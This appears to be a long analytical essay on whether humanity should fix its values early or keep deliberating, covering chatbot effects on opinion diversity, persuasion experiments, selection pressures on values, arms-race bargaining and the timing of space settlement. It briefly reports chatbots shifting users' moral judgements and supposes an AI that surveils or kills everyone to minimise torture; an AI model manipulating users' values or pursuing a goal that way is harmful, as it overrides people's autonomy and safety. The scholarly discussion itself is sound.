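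Whether this ends badly depends on how much people and the chatbot trust each other. The group settles confidently on a false answer if the product of three numbers is above 1: the number of people, the weight the chatbot gives to each person's belief, and the weight each person gives to the chatbot's. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are above 0.1. Having millions of users would not necessarily push the product above 1, because, as Qiu and his colleagues point out, people give each opinion less weight in a larger group.

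The paper also reports a simulation with 100 agents, all played by a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether a falling population is good for future generations. In each round, they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that had read all their opinions. On every topic, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the agents were copies of one model, were told how much to trust the authority, and received no new evidence from the world. People think less alike and have other sources of information.

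Qiu and his colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in the users' messages, picked out the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these were. The variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. It also took a downward turn on each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, though one of the three results was unclear on other measures of variety. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

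Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they do not know why the drops happened. Their study also measures what people type, which is a poor guide to what they believe. Someone who finds that a new version is good at one kind of task may give it more of that work without changing their beliefs. To show that the loop itself reduces diversity, the researchers want randomised experiments, which AI companies are in the best position to run.

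### Is opinion becoming less diverse?

USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, reports that researchers claim cognitive diversity is shrinking worldwide as billions of people use the same few chatbots. The experimental evidence is more modest. De Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis of 19 studies, described in *Doom Researching* (2026), found that AI use made people's ideas slightly more alike. The effect was weaker in open-ended tasks than in tasks that restricted what people could suggest.

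Writing experiments show how this might happen. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who wrote with an AI assistant covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone, and the topics depended on whether the assistant's suggestions were favourable or critical. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) found that AI help made the structure of students' essays more alike, but that different instructions to the same model could make it more varied. The narrowing therefore depends partly on how the assistant is designed.

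In politics, AI may push people's views further apart. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) examined comments on an online platform before and after the release of ChatGPT. Liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, while hostility between the two sides fell. This looks more like the DeepMind loop than Qiu's, since people moved further in the direction they already leaned. A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because other things also changed after ChatGPT came out.

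Personalised assistants could keep everyone's opinions exactly as they were without reducing the variety of opinions. Counting how many different opinions remain is therefore not enough to tell whether assistants keep people from changing their values.

### Chatbots that change minds

Other experiments suggest that AI can speed up changes of mind. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), about 44% of people who discussed US political issues with a language model said the conversation had changed their views. Tomašev and colleagues themselves cite a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%. People moved away from beliefs they held firmly, probably towards the truth, and the effect lasted at least two months.

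Chatbots can change moral judgements too. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, gave 124 people 20 moral dilemmas to discuss with one of two chatbots. One based its arguments on rules that nobody should break, and the other on what would produce the most wellbeing overall. Each chatbot made its users more inclined towards its own way of reasoning, but no less inclined towards the other. Two weeks later, the difference between the groups was smaller but still clear, at 0.53 standard deviations for rule-based reasoning and 0.73 for reasoning about consequences.

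Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found that a chatbot could push the same people towards stricter judgements in some cases and more lenient ones in others. On a nine-point scale of immorality, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency. Both changes were still present about two weeks later. The study had only 53 participants, whose average age was 23. The chatbot also always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme answers tend to drift that way when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report that their checks ruled this out as the explanation.

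These results count against any claim that AI must keep people's values as they are. They don't show that an ordinary assistant, with no instructions to persuade, would make its users more open-minded. Lyu's chatbots are also a small-scale example of the DeepMind model's second extension, in which a company's fixed values draw everyone's values towards the same point. An assistant of that kind might change its users' values quickly at first and then make further change harder.

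To find out whether AI assistants slow changes in people's values, researchers would need to follow people for years and compare those whose assistants remember their past opinions with those whose assistants don't. Two weeks is enough to see whether a new opinion lasts, but researchers would need much longer to see whether someone has stopped forming new ones.

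## What is the case for fixing some values early?

Some people would welcome an assistant that held its users to their present values. They think undirected change is more likely to destroy good values than to improve them, and that a society that refuses to commit to any values may end up living under someone else's.

### How much can values change before little of worth is left?

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the minds that shape it inherit human values in detail. He would welcome a galaxy full of beings with unfamiliar bodies and pleasures he could not understand, but he thinks it will exist only if somebody wants it, and most possible minds would not.

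He supports this by imagining minds that lack only one human value. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued feelings, but not the things they are about, might enjoy the sense of helping a friend without helping anyone. A mind that did not value conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent mind would have no reason to see this as a mistake. Any agent that is learning which actions work best has to explore for a while, but once it has found a good option, it usually gains most by repeating it. He thinks the human desire for novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity of our evolution. A mind without that desire would judge its values by those same values and find nothing missing. So a value could disappear permanently without anyone having decided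 to lock anything in.

Yudkowsky wants to preserve what he calls metamorals, the standards by which people judge that one moral view improves on another, rather than today's opinions. This fits his 2004 proposal, in which humanity's better-informed wishes could rewrite the initial rules. He therefore favors deliberation about most questions, but thinks it has to start from standards that somebody has kept intact.

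His examples apply better to a mind that engineers build from scratch than to a human society. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), mentions Katja Grace's observation that they are very specific ways of being slightly different. Each example removes a value entirely, but people's values usually shift by degrees. Someone who becomes a little harder to bore does not replay one experience forever. Gradual change would do this much damage only if something pushed values in the same direction for a very long time.

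### How selection could remove what people value

Bostrom described such a pressure in *The Future of Human Evolution*, published in 2004. It works as follows:

1. Some beings spend part of their time and wealth on things they enjoy for their own sake, such as art, play and friendship. Others spend less.
2. Those who spend less have more left for work, expansion and making copies of themselves.
3. Their successors inherit the same priorities, so their share of the population and its resources grows.
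4. Eventually nearly everyone alive does nothing but work, although nobody was ever persuaded that this was a good way to live.

Bostrom suggests that art and play evolved because they once gave people an advantage, for example by showing off their abilities to mates and allies. Evolution could remove these activities if future minds had more efficient ways to prove what they could do. In another of his scenarios, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules until no conscious being remains, and the economy keeps growing with nobody to benefit from it.

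A small advantage is enough. Suppose a group that has given up leisure starts with 1% of the world's resources, and the ratio of its resources to everyone else's grows by a fixed percentage each year.

| Yearly growth in the ratio | Years until the group has half of all resources | Years until it has 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,600 | 9,200 |
| 0.5% | 920 | 1,840 |
| 1% | 460 | 920 |
| 5% | 94 | 188 |

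MacAskill once imagined a long reflection of 10,000 years. If nothing restrained competition during that time, a group that grew a tenth of a percent faster each year because it spent the least time reflecting would end up with nearly everything.

Bostrom argues that under some conditions the only remedy is a globally coordinated policy that changes what competition rewards. One such policy would be a tax that cancelled the working group's advantage and that the group could not escape. The world would have to introduce the policy early, because the group is easy to overrule when it has 1% of all resources and may be impossible to overrule when it has half. This supports limiting competition early more than fixing a list of values, though whoever set the tax would need some idea of what it was for.

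The model assumes that people who value leisure insist on having it now. A patient group could work as hard as its rivals until there was nothing left to compete for, and then enjoy its leisure. Selection would then favour patience, which is compatible with almost any final goal. But a group that postponed art and friendship for thousands of years might no longer want them by the end.

### Hanson's worry about too little selection

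Hanson argues in *Beware Cultural Drift*, an essay from April 2024, that the values people share are now under too little selection. The essay comes first in *My Culture Posts*, his list of his writing on the subject.

Hanson thinks humanity owes its success to copying. People copy useful habits from one another, and groups with better habits grow or attract imitators. In a passage reproduced in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he says this works only if variety and selection are strong enough to keep up with changes in the environment and random changes inside each culture. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a reader's reconstruction of a talk he gave in 2024, he thinks this condition no longer holds because there are far fewer separate cultures than a few centuries ago, and less famine and war to eliminate the ones that work badly. People still change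 their shared norms quickly, but Hanson (2024) says in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* that reason does not drive most of these changes.

Robin Hanson's main evidence is the fall in birth rates, which he connects to broken cultural evolution in the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. If women have 1.4 children on average and a stable population needs 2.1, each generation is two-thirds the size of the one before, and after ten generations fewer than 2% of the original number remain. A community of 400,000 that doubled every 20 years, roughly the size and growth rate of the American Amish, would pass 13 billion in 300 years. These calculations show how a popular set of values could disappear because the people who hold it have too few children, even if nobody persuades them to abandon it. The growth figure is a poor forecast, since children leave such communities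 and land runs out.

The weakness of this argument is the link it draws between births and values. Attitudes can change much faster than birth rates could explain, as Huemer's example of American racists showed. People take up ideas from strangers, so a society with few children can still spread its values. Jackson and Medvedev's survey results also fit poorly with the idea of a single world culture, since countries' values moved apart on most questions, though Hanson is mainly concerned with elites.

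An adaptive culture can also be morally bad. A culture is adaptive in Hanson's sense if it helps its members survive and multiply, and slave societies did that for thousands of years. He could answer that a value does no good once nobody is left to hold it. That is true, but it only shows that a value's holders must survive for it to do any good, not that a value is good because it helps them survive.

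Hanson's diagnosis could persuade someone to fix present values before they drift further, but he does not draw this conclusion himself. In *Staying Like Foragers*, he says people with a forager's outlook believe that norms and governments must protect shared human values from competition. In his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book, he guesses that values would converge much faster under a central body that regulated competition than under competition itself. He suspects many who favour such a body think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose a fair contest.

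So Bostrom's argument supports less competition, and Hanson's supports more variety and selection. They can both be right only about different things. Competition between companies or armies might be so fierce that anyone who stops to enjoy life loses out, while norms about family and status, which rivals mostly share, drift with nothing to correct them. A government that tried to fix values in place in response would have to know which values were under competitive pressure and which were drifting.

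### What if somebody else commits first?

A society that keeps its options open may have them taken away by others. MacAskill rejects complete laissez-faire for this reason in his 2022 book (quoted in Hanson's review on Overcoming Bias). He expects that the ideologies that produced the most military power and tried to eliminate their competitors would suppress all the others. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he remarks that not locking in one's values "might seem morally reckless", since a fascist regime could take over later.

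Suppose that two countries each rate both staying uncommitted at 10, locking in their own values first at 8, and having the other do so first at 0. A country that waits can expect 10 × (1 − p), where p is the chance that its rival will move first, so waiting is better only if p is below 20%. Distrust alone may therefore lead both to rush to commit, even though both would prefer that neither did.

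Fascists could reason in the same way. If every ideology followed this argument and tried to lock itself in first, we would have no reason to expect a good result, because the winner will be whoever is quickest and has the fewest scruples. The argument is a much better case for an agreement that lowers p on both sides. MacAskill thinks two countries might want an AGI-enforced treaty to avoid the waste of economic conflict or war, and notes that the treaty need not last indefinitely.

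A society can also defend itself without settling most of its values. Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that would abolish human dignity or democracy as basic principles, and it allows the Constitutional Court to ban parties that try to overthrow the democratic order. The drafters remembered how the Nazis had used the freedoms of the Weimar Republic to destroy it, so they permanently ruled out a few options. The court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. Germans have since changed their minds about many other things, including divorce and homosexuality.

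### Would democracy survive the end of human labour?

A democracy without foreign enemies could still lose its values from within. States first appeared about 5,000 years ago, and for most of that time nearly all of them were dictatorships. Democracy has been spreading for only about 200 years. If its spread depended on economic conditions that are about to end, people who want to keep it may not have long to act.

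The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson give such an economic explanation in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*. They argue that elites accept democracy when they have less to fear from voters than from a revolt. In farming societies, the rich owned land, which the poor could easily seize and divide. A factory is hard to divide without ruining it, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrial employers also gained from the schools that voters wanted. Meanwhile, workers moved into cities, where they could organise, and governments came to need them for mass armies.

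Machines that could do every job would reverse most of this. Strikes and refusals to fight would lose their force, as they would under an AGI-enforced constitution. Most people would live on welfare payments and have good reason to demand more, while the machines' owners would no longer benefit from educating them or keeping them healthy. The rich would then have more to fear from voters and less from a revolt.

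Ordinary people can still demand guarantees of their political rights in return for their work and cooperation, but later they may have nothing to offer. This is the most persuasive argument for fixing some values early, because it does not require anyone to believe that today's values are the best possible.

The history behind the argument is less secure. The theory leaves out culture and does not explain every transition to democracy. A 200-year trend is also weak evidence by itself, since Europe's witch hunts rose and collapsed in about that time, while Christianity and Islam have lasted far longer. A written guarantee would do little if the people who controlled the robots could ignore it, so the most important commitment may be about who controls the robots.

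### Could anyone word a permanent ban?

Some outcomes seem so bad that people should rule them out no matter what else they decide. MacAskill gives the example of a world dictator who tortures his enemies for entertainment, and nobody needs a theory of ethics to condemn that. But it is hard to write a ban that will still prevent the right things when circumstances are very different.

The 1984 United Nations Convention against Torture defines torture as severe suffering intentionally inflicted on a person, for a purpose such as punishment or obtaining a confession, with the involvement of a public official. It excludes suffering that arises only from lawful punishment. Suppose a company runs a trillion digital minds, who suffer as a side effect of their work. The company is not a public official, it does not intend the suffering, and the minds may not count as persons. If the founders of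 a world government had made this definition permanent, the company would be acting legally.

They could widen the ban by dropping the intention requirement, but then it would also cover most animal farming and, unless they wrote an exception, painful surgery. They could protect every being that can suffer, but people disagree about which beings those are. Yudkowsky admits in *Value is Fragile* that consciousness still confuses him, even though he thinks a universe without it might as well not exist. Carlsmith knows people who doubt that moral importance is so closely tied to consciousness.

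A ban could instead protect any being with more than a certain chance of being able to suffer. If the threshold were 10%, the company could legally run a trillion minds with a 5% chance each, and the expected number of sufferers would be 50 billion. If it were 0.1%, the ban might extend to insects and make most farming illegal. Wherever the founders set the threshold, companies would have a reason to design minds that fell just below it.

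The ban also has to limit what people do rather than set a goal for its enforcer. A rule against torturing anyone leaves people free to do other things. An AI with the goal of making torture as rare as possible might watch everybody constantly, or kill everyone so that nobody could be tortured.

Despite these problems, an imprecise ban would be worth having. Any sensible wording would cover a dictator who tortures his enemies for fun, and he is the person it is most important to stop. But someone would have to interpret the ban in unclear cases, so the founders must still decide whom to trust.

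### Where does distrust stop?

Carlsmith asks why people who distrust the values of AI systems should trust other humans. The theoretical support for Yudkowsky's claim is an idea called extremal Goodhart. Two sets of values can lead to nearly the same ordinary choices but to completely different ones when a powerful agent searches every possible way of arranging the universe. The agent picks an extreme option, and similarity in ordinary choices is no evidence that this option will be good by both sets of values.

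This reasoning applies to humans as well as machines. Carlsmith borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, who points out that utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Taken to extremes, one morality might fill the universe with drugged rats and the other with people singing hymns in giant jewelled cubes. Utilitarians also diverge from each other at the extremes. Those who want as much happiness as possible would fill the universe with bliss, while those who care only about reducing suffering would prefer it empty. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept endless repetition or a life of simulated experiences, outcomes that Yudkowsky treats as the loss of nearly everything.

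The same distrust can extend to one's own future self. Reading a book or falling in love might alter a person's values slightly, and if slight differences are fatal, she should want to take control of the universe before her values change. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion or attribute it to Yudkowsky, but he argues that anyone who wants to fix values because they are fragile must explain why their argument does not imply it. The usual answer is that humans would agree after enough reflection, which he calls a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

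He thinks much of the problem comes from imagining that one agent will control everything. People with different values live together fairly well, partly because none of them has to find out what the others would do with unlimited power. A reader commenting on the essay supports this with the example of population growth. If adding people with different values to the world were bad for us, we should prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion, and hardly anyone does. The reader adds that newcomers could still be dangerous if they were warlike or united against everyone else.

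This is a good reply to anyone who wants to lock in their own values, but it does not answer Bostrom. The selection process he describes requires many independent powers with no authority above them. Carlsmith himself says that avoiding a dictator is not enough, and he thinks good values need some power to protect them. Carlsmith's criticism is therefore weaker against early limits on how much power anyone can gain, and on how they may compete for it, than against an early choice of values.

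### Fixing less than a moral code

A society could fix a few prohibitions and leave its other values open. International law already does something similar with its peremptory norms, which forbid slavery, torture and genocide. A treaty that conflicts with one of these norms is void, and states can replace the norm only with another of the same standing. Such prohibitions protect people against atrocities that very different moralities condemn, at least where someone can enforce them. Enforcement in distant star systems is a separate problem.

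Prohibitions do nothing to make the future good. A ban on slavery would permit a universe full of paperclips, and it might permit Bostrom's joyless workers, who could all be volunteers. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill suggests that committing only to minimal moral norms could lead inexorably to a more thorough lock-in. Enforcement is one way this could happen, since the enforcers would have to watch for violations and rule on unclear cases, and each permanent ruling would leave later generations less to decide.

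Fixing a procedure, such as democratic voting, leaves later generations free to correct the founders' moral mistakes. It also comes closer to what Yudkowsky wants to preserve, if the procedure includes good standards for judging arguments. But it is vulnerable to changes in who takes part. In a country with 50 million voters, a company that could copy digital citizens might create 51 million who shared its opinions and win every election. Denying copies the vote would prevent this, but it might also exclude most of the beings whose interests were at stake. A group that multiplied faster than others would also come to win elections, though more slowly, as it gained votes along with resources.

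Commitments that expire limit the damage from a mistake, and rivals may accept them more readily because a bad bargain would bind them for a few decades rather than forever. However, good rules expire along with bad ones. If each century's voters had a 99% chance of renewing a ban on slavery, the ban would have only a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years without a break. Expiry also favors whoever is strongest when the date arrives, and leaders could spend the years before it making sure they are the strongest.

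A society could make the ban on slavery permanent but have the enforcers' powers lapse every 20 years unless voters renewed them. The ban would then not have to survive a hundred votes in a row. Voters could also dismiss enforcers who had abused their powers, but only if the enforcers' robots would obey the vote.

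## Why deliberate before large-scale space settlement is possible?

Laws that lapse unless voters renew them can restrain only people whom a government can still reach. A group that settled another star would be years away even at the speed of light, and one that left for another galaxy might never be reachable again. A guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast suggested that people might want to work out what "should be true for all our descendants" while everyone still lives on or just above one planet. On that view, they would need to decide before large-scale settlement begins, because afterwards nobody could apply one decision to everybody.

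A great deal depends on that decision. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill points out that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. The Sun alone gives off more than a billion times the energy that reaches Earth, the Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, and some 20 billion galaxies are close enough to reach.

The expansion of space carries the most distant galaxies away so fast that nothing launched today could ever reach them, although their old light still reaches us. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region people can still influence the affectable universe. It holds only about 6% of the galaxies we can observe, according to Freethink's *94% of the universe's galaxies are permanently beyond our reach*.

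### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilisation could start settling every reachable galaxy within decades of beginning work. They rely on known physics and assume that people will eventually be able to build anything nature has built, including intelligence and machines that copy themselves, and to automate any task they can perform.

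The plan uses probes, uncrewed spacecraft that can build industry and more probes where they land. Each carries a payload of 30 grams. A small acorn weighs about one gram and can grow into an oak tree, which makes more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore think 30 grams is enough for a machine that lands on an asteroid, collects sunlight and raw material, and builds larger machines. Their cautious upper limit is 500 tonnes, the weight of a self-copying probe that an engineer designed in 1980.

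Stopping the probe is harder than launching it, because a launcher near the Sun can provide the acceleration but the probe has to carry its own rocket to slow down. The amount of fuel this takes rises steeply with the probe's speed. The last column of the table shows how long the launches would take if they used the whole energy output of a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun.

| Rocket for slowing down | Cruising speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass per probe | Bright galaxies in reach | Time to power every launch |
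|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

With the 500-tonne payload, the same launches would take between about 900 and 11,400 years.

The collectors would be made from Mercury. Automated mines, powered at first by one square kilometre of solar panels, would take the planet apart and turn half of its mass into thin mirrors orbiting the Sun. A third of the sunlight the mirrors catch would become useful energy, and a tenth of that energy would lift material off the planet. On these figures, each square metre of mirror could lift enough material in a year for more than 100 further square metres, though processing the material and putting it in place would take five years. Mercury would be completely dismantled in 31 years, with most of the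 material removed in the last four.

### The weak points in the plan

Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust one of the two weakest points in their design. At 99% of the speed of light, a particle weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe with the energy of a grenade. To expect one probe to arrive, a civilisation would have to send

R = e^(dAρ)

probes, where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of dangerous dust. For the most distant galaxies R is about 31, so the plan allows for 40. But the density is in the exponent, and ten times as much dust would raise R to 31 multiplied by itself ten times, or roughly 700 trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that it would then be difficult to get beyond the nearest few dozen galaxies.

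The other weak point is the rockets' efficiency, since a small loss greatly increases the fuel they need. The building time is also uncertain. The calculation assumes the factories exist, but nobody has made a machine that can copy itself from bare rock. It also doesn't explain how anyone would cool Mercury's core while digging through it. But five years is a long time for an automated factory to turn ore into mirrors, so the 31-year estimate could be too high or too low.

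These doubts affect the date much more than the conclusion. Even a 3,000-year project would be brief compared with the journey to the furthest galaxies, which would take billions of years. Excess dust is the exception, because it might put other galaxies out of reach, though the stars of the Milky Way would remain reachable.

### Would first claims be final?

If star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill suspects, whoever claims them first could keep them. In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, he notes that owners could later trade them or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first claims. If star systems belonged to whoever claimed them first, the groups that happened to be strongest when settlement began could stay strongest permanently.

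Latecomers also could not catch up on the way, because a probe that leaves a year later at the same speed stays a year behind, and a probe near the speed of light can hardly go any faster. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, two or three generations of probes are enough to reach every star, so a short period of launches could determine who gets nearly everything.

A long reflection would therefore need every capable group to hold back, and one defector might end it. Armstrong and Sandberg list groups that might not wait, including space enthusiasts, some religious movements, utilitarians who want to fill the universe with value, and criminals or persecuted minorities who want to escape. A government that only wanted to prevent escapes might have to send police probes everywhere first. Even civilisations that would prefer an empty universe could seize it for fear that another was about to.

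This passage is about aliens, and it gives reasons why such groups might expand, not evidence that any has. But the last reason also applies to the two countries that rush to lock in their values because neither trusts the other. Even with good intentions, such rivals would need some way to check that the other was not preparing a launch if they were to keep waiting.

### A race that wastes what it is for

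Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) considers how a race to settle space would affect its resources. Settlers who reach a new star can save its resources for later or use them to build more and faster ships. Those who build the ships reach the next stars first. After many such steps, the frontier belongs to the descendants of whoever put the most resources into ships, whatever the first settlers valued, and they have used up the systems behind them.

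Armstrong and Sandberg reply that this model depends on short hops and many generations. If a civilisation launches probes directly from home to every galaxy, only two steps may separate the original culture from its last colony, too few for selection to change much.

Their reply deals with the selection but not with the race. Suppose two rivals send antimatter probes with 30-gram payloads to the same star, 10,000 light-years away. The rocket equation that Armstrong and Sandberg use gives the following costs for going faster:

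| Cruising speed | Launch mass | Launch energy (99% = 1) | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of light speed | 3.2 kg | 1 | 10,101 years |
| 99.9% | 24 kg | 27 | 10,010 years |
| 99.99% | 186 kg | 670 | 10,001 years |

If both rivals go from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light, they arrive in the same order as before but use 27 times as much energy. The Sun could easily supply that energy, so they would waste little if they raced only at the first launch. They would waste far more if they kept racing from every new star, as in Hanson's model, or fought over the stars they reached.

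### Could the contest end sooner?

Some people who work on space governance expect the contest for other stars to be decided before anyone reaches one. A group that controlled most of the Sun's energy could launch more probes than everyone else combined and stop its rivals' probes, for example by blocking the lasers that propel them. A small lead might be enough to gain that control. On the 31-year schedule for dismantling Mercury, most of the planet is taken apart in the last four years, so a rival that started five years late might find very little left.

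In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the expansion of Russia, whose territory grew 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. Russia is still powerful largely because of that land. In space, a country could gain a similar advantage without attacking anyone, because it would be taking territory that nobody owns yet.

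The contest might even be decided on Earth. Machines that can build an industry on an asteroid could presumably build one in a desert, and any country that had them would use them at once. The country with the best AI might then dominate the others before it had much of a presence in space. In that case, rules for dividing the stars would matter only if that country chose to follow them.

If this is right, the deadline for deliberation is earlier and much less definite than the first interstellar launch. An agreement that covered only other stars might take effect after somebody already had the power to ignore it, so people who want to keep the choice open would also need limits on what anyone can take inside the solar system.

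### Agreeing while nobody knows who will win

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some agreements are possible only in advance. Their example is the race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. Before either has won, each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them. The winner would have no such reason to share afterwards.

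A simple model shows how the opportunity fades. Suppose a share x of all resources is worth √x to whoever holds it, so that the first gains matter most. A country with a chance p of winning everything then has an expected value of p from racing. It will therefore accept a guaranteed share of at least p², since a share of p² is also worth p.

| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader accepts | Smallest share the rival accepts |
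|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% |

The leader would agree to an equal split until its chance of winning passed about 71%. Bargains remain possible after that, but they become more and more unequal, and a leader certain of winning has no reason to accept less than everything.

The result depends on how much people value additional resources. Someone who thinks twice as many happy people is always twice as good would be indifferent between a guaranteed 20% of the resources and a 20% chance of getting them all. Uncertainty about the outcome would therefore give her no reason to agree to a split, though she might still want to avoid the waste of a race. People who want resources for themselves have a stronger reason to agree, because nobody could enjoy a billion galaxies a billion times as much as one.

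Countries also already have some idea of who is likely to win. The United States has many of the leading AI companies and, in SpaceX, by far the busiest launch company. The argument also does little for countries that have no chance of winning. In Rawls's thought experiment, people choose the rules of society without knowing who they will be, so they take care to protect the weakest. Real negotiators know which country they represent, so an early agreement between likely winners is easier to reach than one that is fair to everybody else.

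### Are early rules bound to be bad ones?

People today may know too little to make good rules for space. In 1494, Spain and Portugal divided the newly found lands beyond Europe by drawing a line down the Atlantic. No European had yet reached the South American mainland, and Portugal gained a claim to Brazil largely by luck. England and France had not agreed to the line and ignored it, and nobody consulted the people who already lived in those lands.

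This is a good objection to dividing up star systems now, but a weaker objection to agreeing to wait. In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, 12 countries left the existing territorial claims unresolved and barred new ones. The treaty still holds, though countries have never had much temptation to break it, since Antarctica is expensive to reach and there is little money to be made there.

MacAskill wants rules about space to be explicitly temporary, because he thinks nobody yet has the wisdom to say how people should use its resources. He mentions Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites and began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and the permanent agreements took effect four years after that. Other countries joined partly because the first terms were temporary.

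He also suggests that the next space treaty include a clause requiring international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, perhaps with an exception for science. He thinks negotiators might accept it without much argument. Rules could also be agreed in advance but take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's.

Future AI advisers could understand space settlement far better than we do, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if we left the whole question to them, their advice would come too late if somebody had already launched settlement probes. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest a temporary ban on sending such probes beyond the solar system, so that people would have time to use the advice.

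A powerful enough country could break any of these rules. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if seizing space resources clearly violated international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. A rule might therefore be useful even if it never restrained the leading country directly, because other countries would know to act when it was broken.

### What does waiting cost?

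In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates that the affectable universe shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. The region's edge is about 16.5 billion light-years away and comes one light-year closer each year, measured in today's distances. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the region loses about 3 divided by 16.5 billion of its volume each year, or one part in 5.5 billion.

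The table multiplies Ord's figure by the length of the delay.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost, out of 20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.000002% | 400 |
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% | 4,000 |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 40,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 4 million |

Freethink estimates the yearly loss at about 160 billion stars, or one major galaxy's worth. This is consistent with losing four galaxies a year, because most galaxies are much smaller than ours. Stars also burn fuel while nobody is using their light. The Sun uses about one ten-billionth of its lifetime fuel supply each year, and burning at this rate adds to the loss without changing its order of magnitude.

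These losses are enormous in absolute terms but tiny as a share of the total. A delay of 1,000 years would make up for its losses if it raised the expected value of the future by one part in five million. Better engineering could also gain many times more than a long delay would lose. Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter probes reach more than five times as many galaxies as their fusion probes, so a civilisation with only fusion rockets would gain by waiting a million years for antimatter ones, if nobody else launched first.

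Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that safety matters far more than speed in settling space. He estimated that every second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies means losing the potential for at least 100 trillion human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

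The same arithmetic is a reason against deliberating in a dangerous world. Ord estimates that the yearly risk from natural disasters alone is 5,000 times the yearly loss to cosmic expansion. The loss to expansion is small enough to leave plenty of time to deliberate, so the main drawback of a long delay is the chance that something goes wrong during it.

### The cost to people alive now

Waiting looks more expensive to someone who cares mainly about people who already exist, since they will die if it takes too long. Bostrom acknowledged this in 2003 and has since developed it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with a fatal disease. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy young adult's, life expectancy would be about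 1,400 years. Building it at once would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance p that it killed everyone satisfied

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below about 97%.

This first calculation leaves out the possibility that safety research would lower p if people waited. When Bostrom includes it, he finds that some delay is often worthwhile, and in many cases he favours moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible, then pausing briefly before full use. He sets aside the interests of future generations, so the result does not conflict with *Astronomical Waste*, which answers a different question.

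His argument about AI applies only weakly to settling other stars. People alive today could gain a great deal from new medicines, and perhaps from industry elsewhere in the solar system, but none of them would live longer because a probe left for the Andromeda galaxy in 2060 instead of 3060. They would therefore lose almost nothing from a ban on leaving the solar system, whereas they might die because of a long pause in AI. A ban would still be a loss to would-be emigrants and to anyone who wanted distant colonies as insurance against a disaster near the Sun, though settlements inside the solar system would protect against most disasters on Earth.

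### What does the law forbid?

The main legal restraint is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which every spacefaring country has joined. Article I makes space "the province of all mankind" and gives every country free access to it. Article II forbids countries to claim territory there by declaring sovereignty, by occupation or by any other means. Article VI makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, concludes that these articles also apply to missions beyond the solar system, because none of them has special provisions for other stars.

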